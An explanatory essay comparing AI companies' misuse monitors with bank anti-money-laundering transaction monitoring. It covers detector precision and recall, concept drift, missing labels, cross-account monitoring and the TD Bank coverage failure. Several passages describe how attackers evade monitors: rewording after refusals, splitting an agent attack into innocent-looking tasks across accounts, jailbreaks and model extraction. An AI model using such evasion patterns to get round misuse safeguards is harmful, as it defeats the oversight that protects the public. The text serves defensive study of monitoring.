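# Keeping AI misuse monitors up to date: what bank transaction monitoring shows

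## What is a misuse monitor, and what do banks do that resembles it?

A misuse monitor is the system an AI company uses to find and act against people who use its models for harm, such as fraud, cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. Automated detectors score or label messages, conversations or whole accounts. Human reviewers look at the cases the detectors pass on, and a set of rules determines what happens to the user. The usage policy lists the harm categories, which are the kinds of misuse the company forbids and expects the monitor to find.

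Banks have run similar systems, called transaction monitoring, for decades. These systems automatically search customers' transactions for signs of money laundering (passing off the proceeds of crime as honest income) and other offences. Banks and AI companies both face opponents who change their methods once they learn what gets caught, so a monitor that nobody updates gets worse, a problem that engineers call concept drift. Banks have struggled with this problem for far longer, and under laws that put many of their failures on the public record. Their experience is therefore useful evidence for AI companies, as long as the two kinds of system are alike in the respects that matter.

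### One conversation

Suppose a user asks Claude, the model family of the US company Anthropic, for a program that copies saved passwords out of a web browser and sends them to a distant server. Several detectors read the exchange as it happens. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), these detectors are themselves Claude models, each instructed or further trained to look for one type of violation. Uploaded images go through a simpler check, in which software compares each image's digital fingerprint with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Other companies may monitor misuse differently.

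A detector of this kind typically produces a score, and the company acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. A lower threshold catches more misuse, but it also flags more security students and system administrators, who have honest reasons to ask about stolen passwords.

Some of the consequences are immediate. Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that a model receives ahead of the user's words) to steer the answer away from harm, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the model from answering. With its newest models, it can also send flagged questions to weaker models. *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for Anthropic's most capable generally available model, describes the routing used in most applications: cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that is less useful to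 an attacker.

A false alarm does fairly little harm when it leads to rerouting, so the company can tolerate many of them. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Human investigators could not read close to one session in twenty on a service of that size, so a threshold that works for rerouting may be useless for choosing what people review.

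Other consequences take longer, because one request seldom shows what a user intends. The password program might be homework. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older description of the process, mentions rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and reviews, with people deciding the edge cases. An alert is a case that a detector passes on for review. For possible cyber misuse, software also summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an account whose requests look harmful only in bulk. If the password request turns out to be one of forty similar requests, the company may warn the user or close the account.

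Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The bans include breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported countries, so the total is not a count of dangerous users. The small number of reversals is weak evidence that the bans were accurate, because fewer than 4% of the banned accounts led to an appeal and someone banned by mistake may go to a competitor instead.

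A few cases go on to a specialist team. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, investigators work out what the user was doing, identify the person or group where the evidence allows, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they have learned with governments and partners "when relevant". The company largely decides whether a case reaches the authorities. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) collects such cases from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from a network of fake dating apps to suspected state espionage. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers).

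### One payment

Suppose a small café's owner deposits $9,000 in cash at a US bank on four days in a row. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government, and splitting up a larger sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The owner may be doing that, or the café may have had a week of high sales.

Probably nobody at the bank looks at the deposits on the day they are made. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) describes the standard system, based on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and other specialists. Most banks copy their transactions into the monitoring software in daily, weekly or monthly batches. The software applies its scenarios, which are detection rules such as a limit on cash deposits over five days. The limit can vary with the type of customer, since a café takes in more cash than a salaried clerk. The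 café owner's $36,000 exceeds the limit, so the software raises an alert.

At a large bank, the alert can pass through three levels of staff. Level 1 discards the obvious false alarms. Level 2 looks for real grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for information. Level 3 investigators, who often come from law enforcement, the military or intelligence, search a wider range of records. They can close the case, send it to the team that keeps customer information up to date, or recommend to the officer in charge that the bank file a report. In the United States, this is a suspicious activity report (SAR) and goes to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes agency.

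The bank has 30 days to file its report, and the café owner can usually keep spending the money in the meantime. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets the international standards, calls on countries to make banks report suspicious transactions. As Redhead points out, it does not call on countries to make banks stop them. A small but growing number of financial technology firms do hold payments while they investigate.

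Redhead points out an ambiguity in those standards that also matters for AI companies. One passage calls for banks to check that transactions are consistent with what they know about the customer, and another calls for them to report suspicion. Most banks have concentrated on rules that describe criminal patterns. Redhead thinks this probably explains much of their poor performance, because a bank sees only part of the data and can notice a change in a customer's behaviour more easily than it can recognise a crime. Anthropic does some of both. Its classifiers look for particular kinds of harmful content, and its investigators also compare spikes in an account's activity with typical usage.

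### The law behind the bank system

The American system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which required banks to keep records of their customers' identities and transactions and to report transactions above set amounts. The Act immediately faced a constitutional challenge. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) recounts that the Supreme Court upheld it in 1974, in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz*. The Court gave weight to two facts: the government still needed legal process to obtain the records, and the rules covered specific categories of transaction rather than imposing general surveillance.

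In 1992 Congress gave the Treasury the power to require reports of suspicious transactions, and in 1996 the SAR replaced the various referral forms that banks had been sending to different agencies. This made the job much harder, because a clerk can tell whether a deposit is above $10,000, but to find suspicious deposits somebody has to decide what makes a deposit suspicious and then search for deposits that fit. The law also forbids a bank to tell a customer that it has filed a SAR.

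US law further requires each bank to maintain a programme against money laundering, with these parts:

- internal controls, meaning the policies, procedures and systems (monitoring software among them) by which the bank meets its duties
- independent testing of the programme by people who do not run it
- a named officer who is responsible for it
- training for staff
- customer checks, which establish who the customers are, who owns them if they are companies, and what sort of business to expect from them

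Most countries leave the method of monitoring to the bank. Mexico and Norway are exceptions and require automated systems.

### Measuring a detector

To illustrate detector performance, suppose an AI company's detector scores one million conversations in a day, 1,000 of which are real misuse.

| | Real misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Detector raises an alert | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |
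| Detector raises no alert | 200 | 989,800 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real misuse that the detector catches, here 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the detector flags, here 9,200 out of 999,000, or about 0.9%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real misuse, here 800 out of 10,000, or 8%.

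The detector wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred harmless conversations, but 92 in a hundred of its alerts are false. Because harmless conversations outnumber misuse by 999 to one, even this low error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. If misuse were ten times as common and the detector's recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 47%. A change in precision may therefore reflect a change in the users rather than in the detector.

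The company also sees only part of the table. Reviewers who work through the 10,000 alerts will learn the precision. But the company can only estimate recall, because the 200 missed cases are mixed in with 989,800 harmless ones and it doesn't know how many it missed.

Bankers often use "false positive rate" differently, to mean the share of *alerts* that investigators dismiss. By that definition, the invented detector's rate is 92%. Redhead collected industry estimates of roughly 70% to 95% for real banks, and found that between 2% and 10% of alerts led to a report. Fewer than 10% of those reports were of immediate use to law enforcement. At those rates, a thousand alerts yield at most a hundred reports, of which fewer than ten are immediately useful. The estimates are rough, several come from consultancies, and a report that is no use today may help an investigation years later, but a very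 large share of the effort is still wasted.

### The two systems side by side

| | Bank | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| What is watched | Deposits, withdrawals and transfers, against customer records | Prompts, answers, uploaded files and account activity |
| Who defines the offence | Mainly legislatures, through the criminal law | Mainly the company, through its usage policy |
| Can the act be blocked at once? | Seldom; most monitoring comes after the payment | Often, by steering, refusing or rerouting |
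| What the law requires | A full programme, including reports of suspicion | No general duty to report users |
| Who learns the outcome | The customer hears nothing of a SAR; the bank hears little of what came of it | The user often notices a block or ban; the company may never learn what happened elsewhere |

An AI company has considerable freedom to decide what counts as an offence, and can add a harm category without waiting for a legislature. Anthropic considers possible harms along five dimensions (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy) and asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety to test its policies against the model's answers. An AI company must also settle questions that a bank can leave to the criminal law, such as how much explanation of a known virus is too much.

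Blocking a request immediately can prevent harm instead of recording it. But a user who is refused knows that something in the request triggered the refusal, and can reword it and try again. Anthropic reports that persistent attackers test its safeguards continuously. Banks keep SARs secret, so launderers don't get that kind of feedback, but keeping the secret means letting the money move.

Banks and AI companies both get little outside feedback on their mistakes. Redhead found that the authorities give banks little guidance on what criminals are doing and little response to the reports banks file. One specialist described setting up scenarios as "a shot in the dark". An AI company can read exactly what its user asked for, which is more than a bank learns from a cash deposit, but it may lose track of the finished program once the user takes it elsewhere.

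Two further differences limit how much of the bank model an AI company could copy. First, prompts are more intimate than payments. De Mello Barreto notes that they can directly expose private thoughts and relationships, so courts may demand stronger protections than they accepted for bank records. Second, de Mello Barreto found that, as of March 2025, AI companies had lawful ways to report urgent threats to the authorities but no clear obligation to do so. The exception is child sexual abuse material, which online services must report if they detect it, though they don't have to search for it. Anthropic reported 5,005 such items in the second half of 2025.

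### Customer checks and restricted models

A bank checks its customers to establish who they are and to get an idea of what their normal activity would look like. It monitors customers more closely if they seem riskier. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is vetting people who want access to its most dangerous capabilities.

In November 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which differ mostly in their safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, and the gap came from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

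Applying for cybersecurity access resembles opening a business account at a cautious bank. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its October 2026 version, asks for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and a formal statement about their security controls. For individuals, Anthropic's *Identity verification* requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Individuals can get only the lowest of the three tiers of access. For the highest, Anthropic reviews every new organisation in depth together with the US government. Anthropic also considers whom the work is ultimately for, much as a bank asks who really owns a company. A security firm that wants to use its access on a client's systems has to apply again for that service, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw any access it grants.

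A bank's checks mainly determine how closely it will watch a customer. Anthropic's checks also mean that approved users face fewer automated blocks. In exchange, the programme requires these users to let the company retain data so that it can look for misuse, with some exemptions. By default, people review the automated flags. For approved users, the AI monitor therefore works more like a bank's, because it lets more requests through and relies more on searching for misuse afterwards.

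All of this depends on the approved customer being the one using the model. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys (codes that let software use a model without a person logging in) and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic has told customers in the lowest tier of its cyber programme to stop using such keys by 15 December 2026, and until then the keys expire every seven days. Banks have a similar problem with money mules, who open accounts under their own names, pass every check, and then let a launderer use the accounts.

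## Why does a monitor get worse when nobody changes it?

Engineers build a detector from past cases, so it suits the customers, users and criminals of that period and fits less well once those people change. The same is true of a bank's scenarios, which people write with particular customers and crimes in mind.

### What drift is

Write *x* for everything the detector can see about a case, such as the text of a conversation or the amount, time and parties of a payment. Write *y* for the correct label, with 1 for misuse and 0 for harmless. At any time the cases have a joint distribution, P(*x*, *y*), which gives how often each combination of case and label occurs. Drift is a change in that distribution over time. The distribution splits into two parts:

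P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y*|*x*)

P(*x*) is how often each kind of case appears in the traffic. P(*y*|*x*) is the chance that a case with a given appearance is misuse. P(*y*), the overall share of misuse, is also worth tracking. It is the average of P(*y*|*x*) over the traffic, so it changes only if P(*x*) or P(*y*|*x*) changes, but it has a separate effect on a monitor.

| What changes | Bank example | AI example |
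|---|---|---|
| P(*x*), the traffic | Customers start paying by phone instead of in cash | Users who used to ask short questions hand over whole programming jobs |
| P(*y*), how common misuse is | A gang buys a large batch of stolen card numbers | A rumour of easy money brings in a wave of would-be scammers |
| P(*y*\|*x*), what counts as harmful | A government puts a company under sanctions, so a payment that was legal on Monday is a crime on Tuesday | The company forbids a use that it allowed before |

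Some writers use "concept drift" only for changes in P(*y*|*x*). *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, uses it for any change in the data between training and use. The broader definition is more practical for a monitor, because the people running it usually notice a change well before they know what changed.

A change in the traffic often causes false alarms. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of holidays, when cardholders spend more and in different ways. A detector trained on October's payments may flag legitimate payments in December.

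A monitor's precision rises when misuse becomes more common and falls when it becomes rarer, as in the earlier example of a million conversations. In the card data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied, every detector they plotted had its highest precision in February 2015, the month with the most defrauded cards. All of them had low precision in October 2014, when fraud was rarest. A manager who judged the detectors by precision would have mistaken an increase in fraud for better detection.

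P(*y*|*x*) can change without anybody rewriting a rule. For example, questions about how a program stores passwords are routine until somebody finds a serious flaw in the program. After that, some of the people asking are attackers. New products and new harm categories also change P(*y*|*x*).

Recall falls most when offenders find a new way to commit an old offence. In the notation above, this changes P(*x*|*y*=1), the appearance of misuse. The same offence may be as common as it was last year, but the new cases look like those the detector has learned to classify as harmless.

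### Drift with an opponent

*AMLgentex* is a money laundering simulator built by researchers at AI Sweden and two Swedish banks. The paper describing it (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025) lists natural changes in payments and adaptation by criminals as separate difficulties. A café owner who starts accepting cards changes the bank's data without meaning to, while a launderer who hears that the bank has been asking about repeated cash deposits changes it on purpose.

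Ordinary drift is undirected, so it may hurt a detector, help it or make no difference. Drift caused by opponents tends towards whatever the detector misses, because people who get caught stop or try something else. This drift starts again after each update to the detector. According to Saul and colleagues, malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and revise them until nothing flags them. Customers of an AI company get similar feedback when the model refuses.

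*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) studies jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it is trained to refuse. It distinguishes a switch between two known sources of attacks from a switch to a source the detector has no data on. Both change the traffic, perhaps by a similar amount, but a detector with examples of both known sources can cope with the first switch, so the paper's method raises an alarm only for the second.

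### When falling alerts look like good news

Suppose an AI company's users attempt misuse 1,000 times a month, and its detector catches 98% of those attempts. Then a new method appears that the detector catches only 40% of the time. Over some months, this method grows to 30% of all attempts, while the total stays at 1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old method: attempts | 1,000 | 700 |
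| Old method: caught | 980 | 686 |
| New method: attempts | 0 | 300 |
| New method: caught | 0 | 120 |
| All misuse caught | 980 | 806 |
| All misuse missed | 20 | 194 |
| Recall | 98% | 80.6% |

If *s* is the new method's share of attempts, the detector's recall is 0.98(1 − *s*) + 0.40*s*, or 0.98 − 0.58*s*. Recall falls by 5.8 percentage points for every ten-point increase in the new method's share.

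The company can't see most of this table, but it can see that true alerts have fallen by 18%, from 980 to 806. It would have seen the same 806 alerts if misuse had really fallen to about 822 attempts, all by the old method. So the company might reasonably conclude that its bans are working and move some reviewers to other tasks, even though missed attempts have grown almost tenfold.

A rising count of true alerts would be no more reassuring. If attempts using the new method had added to the 1,000 old attempts instead of replacing some of them, and had again made up 30% of the total, true alerts would have risen to about 1,150, but recall would still have been 80.6%.

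Real declines may also be less steady than this one. Östman and colleagues simulated launderers who used three patterns of transfers for eight weeks and then changed to three others. They trained detectors on the first eight weeks and tested them on periods that reached further and further into the second eight. Performance fell, recovered for a while and then fell again. It recovered because two of the new patterns begin with the same steps as the old ones, with many accounts paying one or one account paying many. It fell again once the later steps dominated the data. A bank that had measured its detector during the recovery would have thought the decline was over. Real launderers may be harder to follow than the simulated ones, which changed on a schedule and did not learn from being caught.

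### Missing labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector on recent cases. To do that, the company needs to know which of them were misuse, and it mostly knows this about cases the old detector flagged.

Researchers have studied the problem most closely in card fraud. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe a system based on one that their industrial partner runs. Detectors score each authorised payment and pass the most suspicious to investigators, who call the cardholders and label the payments as genuine or fraudulent. In most of the experiments, the investigators could check 100 cards a day. The two datasets together contained more than 75 million payments, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Fraud that the investigators don't check is labelled only if the cardholder reports it. After a certain period, perhaps a month, the system counts any undisputed payment as genuine.

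A fraud that both the detector and the cardholder missed therefore enters the training data labeled as an honest payment. In the invented example, the detector flags 120 of the 300 attempts by the new method and misses 180. If the company treats unflagged traffic as harmless when it retrains, the training data will label 180 of these attempts as harmless and 120 as misuse. Retraining on those data could make the detector worse at catching the new method.

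A standard statistical correction for biased samples gives more weight to the cases that the selection process was less likely to pick. When Dal Pozzolo and colleagues applied it to the investigators' labels, the alerts became less precise. The detector had picked those cases because they looked like fraud, so the correction gave the least weight to the cases most likely to be fraud. The same correction worked on a differently biased sample, which the researchers drew from payments above €500.

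The investigators' labels are still very useful because they are recent. The researchers created a sudden drift by joining payments from non-consecutive months. After the join, a detector that relied on the delayed labels lost 12.5% of its precision, while one that also used a separate model trained only on the investigators' labels lost 7.7%. But that separate model, used alone, was by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because it had learned mainly from suspicious ones.

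Card fraud is easy to label because victims receive statements and want their money back. Even so, *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that only 1% of defrauded cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days.

No customer alerts the bank to money laundering by disputing a statement. A conviction would confirm the laundering, but Östman and colleagues note that banks rarely hear of one promptly, if at all, and by then the criminals may have moved on. Insurers who look for laundering have a similar problem. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), their labels are internal conclusions that they reach after limited investigation and without regular feedback from the authorities.

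The labels that do arrive may also over-represent the less evasive criminals. In the simulated payments of *KONTOGRAPH* (2026), only 14.5% of criminal payments ever receive a confirmed label, and evasive variants receive one about half as often as standard variants. These rates don't measure any real bank, but they illustrate a problem with comparing detectors on confirmed cases. A detector that catches the standard variants scores well, and missing the evasive ones barely lowers its score.

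AI companies are probably closer to the laundering case than to card fraud. The person who receives a fraudulent email can't tell which model wrote it, and the company that runs the model seldom hears about the email. Reviewing some unflagged cases would supply some of the missing labels, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues expected card investigators to ignore requests to review them, because each one takes time away from a more suspicious payment.

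### Which detectors age fastest

Some detectors lose their accuracy much faster than others, and the best recent comparison comes from software security. npm is a public registry from which programmers download packages of JavaScript code. Anyone can publish there, and criminals use it to distribute packages that steal data. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 detection tools, some of them in several versions, on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages. Three security experts reviewed the malicious packages, and only those that at least two experts agreed did something malicious stayed in the set. Nearly all the packages with known dates came from 2021 to 2025.

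The researchers kept each tool's settings fixed, so changes from year to year reflect changes in the malware.

| Tool | What it relies on | Share of malicious packages caught |
|---|---|---|
| SAP (decision-tree version) | Statistics about the files and their text | 87% in 2021, 39% in 2023 |
| Cerebro | Patterns learned from sequences of code behaviour | 77% in 2022, 27% in 2024–25 |
| ProfMal | A learned model of each package's behaviour, partly from running it | 90% in 2021, 66% in 2023 |
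| GENIE | Fixed queries about where data flows | Between 4% and 72%, depending on the period |
| Packj (static version) | Any use of sensitive system functions | Above 97% in every period |
| IntelGuard | A language model that compares the code with known attacks | Above 91% from 2021 onwards |

The attackers' code had become simpler and was less often disguised. The average malicious package made about 12.5 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.8 in 2023. The share that used any evasion technique fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024–25. The registry did not scan packages before publication, so most attackers had little need to hide. SAP had learned to treat scrambled text as a warning sign, and that sign disappeared when attackers wrote plain code. Guo and colleagues call this "concept convergence", because malicious packages came to look like ordinary ones. A detector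 can therefore get much worse even when few attackers are trying to evade it.

Their explanation for the stable tools is that attackers freely change how their code looks but keep much the same aims. A package that steals passwords still has to find them and send them somewhere. Tools that analyze what code does should therefore stay effective longer than tools that analyze how it looks.

The evidence for this is good but has weaknesses. Packj caught nearly all malicious packages in every year, but it also flagged more than 6,200 of the 7,288 harmless ones, and a tool that flags almost everything will have stable recall whatever attackers do. IntelGuard is a better example, since about 98% of its alerts were correct. However, it dates from 2026 and draws on more than 8,000 threat reports, some of which may describe the attacks it was tested on. A version frozen in 2021 might have done worse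 in 2023. ProfMal, which does look at behaviour, fell by 24 points in two years. Guo and colleagues conclude from ProfMal that any boundary learned from a fixed collection of examples will become outdated, however rich the information it uses.

Research on Windows malware suggests the same, and it tested detectors that were frozen at a set date. Saul and colleagues took about 50,000 malicious and 41,000 harmless programs, trained two detectors on those from September 2019, and tested them on those from the following twelve months. One detector was a conventional classifier that used static features, such as a file's size and the bytes it contains. The other used behaviour. A language model read reports of what each malicious program did in a sandbox (an isolated computer for running suspect software) and wrote detection rules, and the researchers discarded every rule that flagged a harmless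 program from the training month. The language model also decided uncertain cases.

For nine months, the static classifier missed fewer than 5% of programs from malware families it had trained on. In the next three, it missed 11%, 14% and 15%. The behaviour rules missed between 3% and 7% in every month. Both did worse on families that were new since training, but the rules missed fewer programs than the classifier in eleven of the twelve months. The classifier's miss rate on familiar families rose without warning after nine good months, which is a reason to distrust a validation that is most of a year old.

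Saul and colleagues also tested older machine-learning methods trained on the same behaviour reports. Those methods declined in the second half of the year while the rules held steady, so behaviour alone did not explain the difference. They suggest that a language model can use general knowledge to recognise that an action is suspicious, whereas a classifier may rely on a coincidence in its training data. They point to earlier research in which the word "Spotify" appeared only in the malicious samples, so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of malware.

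The authors recognise that this result may reflect memorisation, because the language model was trained years after the 2019–20 malware appeared and its training data may have described that malware. To check, they wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026, after the model's training data ended, and these rules caught 93.9% of a separate set of 2026 samples. Memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for the rules' accuracy, but the check doesn't test how the rules age, because both sets came from the same year.

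The JailbreaksOverTime study of real conversations found that jailbreak detectors also do worse on newer attacks. For an AI company, the closest equivalent to "what the code does" is probably what a request would help somebody accomplish, rather than its wording. Anthropic's detectors are language models, so they should be better at judging this than a list of forbidden words. But some of them were further trained on examples of a violation, and that training could go out of date as ProfMal's did.

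### When the detector looks at the wrong unit

Every detector evaluates some unit, such as a payment, an account, a message or a conversation. An offender who learns what the unit is can try to make each one look harmless. Structuring works this way. A scenario that adds up one customer's deposits over several days can catch it, but launderers can then spread the money over several people's accounts, a practice called smurfing, so that the scenario no longer adds up the full amount.

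The choice of unit even affects what the right label is. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) looks for smurfing in the network of transfers between accounts, and labels an account as a launderer's if the share of its transactions that are laundering is above a cut-off. With a cut-off of zero, one laundering transaction is enough. With a high cut-off, almost no account qualifies. Accounts with more than 90% laundering transactions are extremely rare in the paper's data, because launderers mix their transfers with ordinary ones.

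A scheme can also be too large for one bank to see in full. In the simulation by Östman and colleagues, some laundering patterns ran through seven of the twelve banks, and each bank saw only its own part.

AI misuse can be split up too. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets. They broke the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic found it by combining evidence from separate sessions.

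Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this while the requests are still coming in. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary detector gives each request a suspicion score, using only the conversation it belongs to.
2. Software converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. Each group keeps its most suspicious conversations. Several moderate scores can together pass a threshold that none of them would pass alone.
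4. When that happens, or when a single request scores high enough, a language model reads the related conversations side by side and decides whether they form part of one attack.

The software compares each new request with a summary of each group, because comparing it with every earlier request would take too long. Few requests reach the fourth step, and about 99% of the traffic is hardly delayed.

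The researchers tested the monitor on 50 simulated cyberattacks, each divided among several accounts and hidden in harmless traffic, mostly from programming agents. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
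| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor also identified attacks up to 31% faster, measured by the number of steps the attacker took before the first block. Speed matters because a monitor that recognises an attack after its last step can only record it.

These are useful gains, but the error rates are high for a large service. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, a test with 272 harmful conversations contains 27,200 harmless ones, and blocking 1.47% of those means blocking about 400. Misuse on a real service may be much rarer than one conversation in a hundred, which would mean more harmless conversations blocked for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor narrows as harmless traffic becomes very large.

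They then asked six people to attack the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. The researchers used the weaknesses these attackers found to improve the monitor, but a careful enough attacker can still hide some of the evidence. Unexpectedly, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks that nobody had divided up, because people working on a jailbreak tried variations of it from one account after another. The monitor was more likely to flag a request when there was more related activity in other sessions, while extra length within one conversation stopped helping fairly early. Evidence from other accounts therefore seems useful even for detecting misuse that fits in a single conversation.

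### Testing traffic in batches

Brown and colleagues still start from a detector that scores individual conversations, so they can detect an attack only if it looks at least slightly suspicious to that detector. Another approach is to test whether a large batch of traffic, as a whole, differs from normal traffic. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies one to people who query a model in bulk in order to copy it. The method converts each query into a list of numbers and uses a function *k* that measures how similar two queries are. With *a* and *a*′ standing for queries from the incoming batch, and *b* and *b*′ for queries from a harmless reference batch, the score is

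MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*)

If both batches come from the same kind of traffic, queries are about as similar across the batches as within them, and the score is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.60 within the incoming batch, 0.50 within the reference batch and 0.45 between the two, the score is 0.60 + 0.50 − (2 × 0.45) = 0.20. To judge whether 0.20 is large, the company compares many pairs of harmless batches and sees how high the score gets by chance.

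Setting that threshold requires no examples of attacks, which avoids much of the problem of missing labels. A related 2026 proposal, *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, tests the numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt. It also identifies the features in which the suspect batch differs, which gives an investigator a starting point. On jailbreaks against the open model Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

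The method needs a reference batch free of attacks. A company that uses last month's traffic as its reference has to rely on the old monitor to have removed the misuse, and any attack method that monitor missed will count as normal. A few attacks in a very large batch may also barely change the score.

Harmless changes also cause problems, because a product launch or the start of the university term can shift the traffic more than a criminal campaign does. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) warns that tests of whether two batches of data are equal raise false alarms over minor differences. It proposes testing whether the new batch is substantively worse than the old one, judged by how many unusual cases it contains.

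Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only changes in P(*x*). If users keep sending the same requests but the harm those requests can do has changed, the test will find no difference between the batches.

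## What happens when a new kind of harm appears?

A test for drift can only examine the traffic it receives. If a company launches a product and nobody connects it to the monitor, people can misuse that product without changing any number the monitor produces. The result is the same if the traffic does arrive but no detector looks for the harm in it. Coverage is the share of real misuse that passes through a detector built to recognise it, and it limits everything else:

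overall recall = coverage × recall on the covered misuse

Suppose a detector catches 95% of the fraud in a company's chat product, but half of all fraud has moved to a programming agent that the detector doesn't monitor. The detector now catches only 47.5% of all fraud (0.5 × 95%). Testing it on chat conversations would still show a 95% catch rate, and retraining it on more chats could not raise the overall rate above 50%.

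### TD Bank's missing transactions

The best-documented coverage failure happened at TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, which pleaded guilty to federal charges in October 2024. Most of the detail comes from FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) and the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. The bank accepted the Justice Department's facts as true but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's additional findings.

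TD Bank installed its monitoring software in 2008 with ready-made scenarios from the vendor, and didn't consider whether they suited its products and risks. The software could examine a payment only if it had a suitable transaction code, and 98% of the bank's domestic automated clearing house (ACH) transfers, the electronic payments that carry wages, bills and money from apps such as Venmo, had none. The system also skipped most cheques and all transfers between accounts at the bank.

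Between January 2018 and April 2024, 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion bypassed the system, or 92% of the bank's transactions by number and 74% by value. The average unmonitored transaction was therefore about $1,250 and the average monitored one about $5,000, so the scenarios covered a larger share of large payments than of small ones. Much of the $18.3 trillion must have been wages and bills. FinCEN says the bank wrongly failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, though this counts only what investigators had found by 2024.

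Some employees noticed the gap early and proposed a scenario for domestic ACH transfers in 2012, but a senior manager rejected it. An internal assessment in 2017 recorded "no active ACH monitoring" for these transfers. Later assessments described ACH as covered, although the system covered only the small international part. According to FinCEN, the error lasted because the bank never mapped or tested which transactions its system received. When a regulator found the gap, the bank replied that it had always considered ACH low-risk, but it could not find any document to support this.

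Meanwhile the scenarios themselves hardly changed:

| Period | What the bank did |
|---|---|
| 2011 | Switched off scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them; they stayed off until late 2022 |
| 2013 | Switched off two scenarios for funnel accounts, which take in cash in one region and pay it out in another, because of poor data |
| Late 2016 to December 2019 | Froze all scenario changes during a software upgrade that it had expected to finish by October 2017 |
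| Late 2019 onwards | Decided to replace the software, and again froze changes; the new system began to operate in August 2024 |

Engineers have a good reason to freeze rules while they move a system, since otherwise they can't tell whether a difference comes from the move or from a new rule. But the first freeze lasted more than two years longer than planned, and the second followed almost immediately. The bank didn't put effective manual checks in place during the freezes. From 2017 to 2021, staff proposed six new scenarios, and the bank implemented none.

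The two agencies disagree about when the bank stopped adding scenarios. The Department of Justice says the bank added none from at least 2014 to late 2022. FinCEN says in a footnote that the bank added a dozen between 2013 and 2015, for terrorist financing, foreign currency and risky or sanctioned countries. An employee claimed in an October 2021 message that the bank had not added a single scenario since it first installed the software. Neither agency's document resolves the conflict. Even on FinCEN's account, the bank went about seven years without a new scenario while its products and customers changed.

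### Why nobody closed the gap

Budget limits explain much of this. Executives worked under a "flat cost paradigm", the bank's term for a rule that budgets should not grow from year to year. The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

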